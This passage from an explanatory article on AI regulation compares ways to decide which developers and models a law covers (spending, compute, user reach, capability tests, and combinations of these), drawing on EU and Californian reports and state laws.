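If a law applied to companies based on their spending, a company would know whether it was covered before it trained a model, and a regulator could check the company's accounts. Large-scale spending also changes more slowly than training methods. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini almost certainly fell below the usual American compute threshold, but a spending rule would still have covered the company's work on it.

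Some dangers also don't come from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal a new training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none above a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the company's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. Regulating individual products works better for medicines, because what a drug's maker does after the drug leaves the factory rarely makes it more dangerous.

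A spending threshold could miss a small company that builds a powerful model. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, DeepSeek-V3's training run would cost about $2.3 million, and a company would need more than 400 such runs to spend $1 billion. This comparison overstates the problem because staff, experiments and failed runs can cost far more than the final run. But costs fall over time, so more companies will be able to build a model of a given capability without reaching the threshold.

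Openly released models create another gap. A law for large companies can make Meta test a model before publishing its parameters. A small company can then download the model, remove its safeguards and offer it to the public without spending anything close to $1 billion.

The sample wording also depends partly on capability, because it counts only spending on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and to reason at least about as well as a typical person. A company that spent $1.2 billion on AI could argue that $300 million went to narrower systems. The regulator would then have to judge the purpose of each project, though this should be easier than measuring each finished model's capability.

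### Counting users

A mediocre chatbot with 100 million users can affect a society in ways that a better one with few users can't. The EU's AI Act therefore lists the number of users among the criteria for classing a model as having systemic risk. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to count users.

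One proposal defines a model's reach as the number of people who interact with it directly. Someone who types a question into a chatbot counts, but someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote doesn't, because otherwise nearly everyone on the internet would count. Companies that offer access to a model would report each month how many people sent it more than a certain number of requests, counting IP addresses for visitors without accounts.

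A model's users are harder to count when other companies connect their apps to it. If 2 million people use a model on its developer's website and another million use it through another company's app, the developer may see that app as a single customer. Röttger and colleagues would therefore require the app's owner to report its users too, and the regulator would add up the figures. Someone who used both services would be counted twice, but the researchers expect the overall effect to be small.

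They expect that any company with thousands of users would have to report, which would probably involve hundreds of companies. A model's reach would affect its legal status only at a much higher level, perhaps millions of users. They leave both numbers open because little public information exists about how many people use each model. They reject download counts and web searches as substitutes because neither shows how many people currently use a model. Surveys wouldn't work well either, because people often don't know which model a chatbot is running.

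Rules based on reach suit risks that build up through ordinary use. If a popular model favours one side of a political argument, repeats gender stereotypes or gives misleading answers about climate change, each conversation may do very little, but millions of them could shift public opinion. Röttger and colleagues think these harms are almost certainly happening already, although they are less severe than the catastrophes people fear from the most capable models.

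Reach is a poor guide to the risk of a cyberattack, because one user is enough to carry one out. It also doesn't show whether a hospital or a power company depends on the model. Nobody can measure reach until people are using the model, so it can't trigger precautions during training. But it can trigger later checks for bias, and the duty to run them could end if people stopped using the model.

The EU's current rules don't fit these risks very well. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a developer of a popular but weak model could argue that the extra duties shouldn't apply. Some of those duties, such as protecting the model from theft, wouldn't reduce political bias. Röttger and colleagues think most of the others are general enough to help, since the report a developer must write on its model could include tests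 for bias.

### Matching the threshold to the duty

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047 and asked three academics to lead a study of how the state should regulate AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, compare four types of threshold with rules in other fields:

| Threshold based on | Example for AI | Similar rule elsewhere | When a developer knows the answer |
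|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US businesses with at most 10 employees are partly exempt from keeping injury records | Usually before training |
| Cost | Training compute | US factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | After development |
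| Impact | Number of commercial users | EU online platforms have extra duties above 45 million monthly users | After release |

Their main advice is to choose a threshold that matches the purpose of the rule. If lawmakers want to spare start-ups, they can use company size. If they want to prevent misuse, tests of dangerous abilities fit better. If they worry about the effects of widespread use, they can count users. The timing has to fit as well. A law can't reasonably require careful handling of training data if a developer doesn't learn that the law applies until after releasing the model.

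Outsiders also need a way to check the result. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them. This led to widespread "null compliance", in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent company broke the rule or had decided it was exempt. Danger thresholds that developers write and interpret themselves have the same weakness.

No single measure does well on all these points, so Bommasani and colleagues favour a combination. They say lawmakers should not use compute alone, though they accept it as an easy first filter. They also advise against ordinary measures of company size, because these would miss small developers such as DeepSeek and include huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

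When a law combines thresholds, its effect depends on whether a model has to meet all of them or only one. Suppose that two thresholds each catch 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. A law that applies only to models meeting both thresholds catches 64% of the dangerous models and 4% of the harmless ones. If meeting one is enough, the law catches 96% of the dangerous models and 36% of the harmless ones. Lawmakers will prefer to require both if they want to reduce the burden on companies, or just one if they fear missing a dangerous model.

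California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set thresholds for both compute and revenue, though in California the revenue threshold applies only to the strictest duties. The compute threshold excludes companies like a supermarket chain that has billions in revenue and experiments with AI but hasn't trained a large enough model. A small company like DeepSeek can still avoid the strictest duties because its revenue is too low, even if its model is above the compute threshold. A rich company can also avoid the rules if its model is efficient enough to stay below the compute threshold.

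The EU's approach is closer to treating either condition as sufficient. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or reach. This should miss fewer dangerous models, but it gives the regulator more discretion and makes it harder for companies to predict whether a model will be designated.

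Lawmakers can also apply the conditions in stages. Vanschoren proposes testing for general capability first, then running the more expensive safety tests only on models that score high enough or that developers intend for high-risk fields. Including high-risk fields would cover specialised models that do badly on the general test. A law could start even earlier, using planned compute or a company's spending to decide who must run any tests. The test results would then determine the safeguards, and the number of users after release would determine who must check for bias.

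General capability tests could also help keep a compute threshold up to date. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a developer reaches a known level of performance with less compute. DeepSeek-V3 at least matched GPT-4's performance with about a sixth of the estimated compute. On that evidence alone, a regulator would lower a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to about 1.6 × 10^24, which would cover V3. The regulator would still need to decide which tests show that two models are equally capable, but a mistake would affect only who gets examined more closely.

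Someone must have the power to make such changes. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a proposal for an industry body, supervised by a government agency, whose rules would legally bind all frontier developers. Such a body could revise its tests faster than a legislature, but it would still need a definition of "frontier developer" to know whom its rules bind. Bommasani and colleagues want governments to be able to replace a measure as well as update its number, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend such changes.
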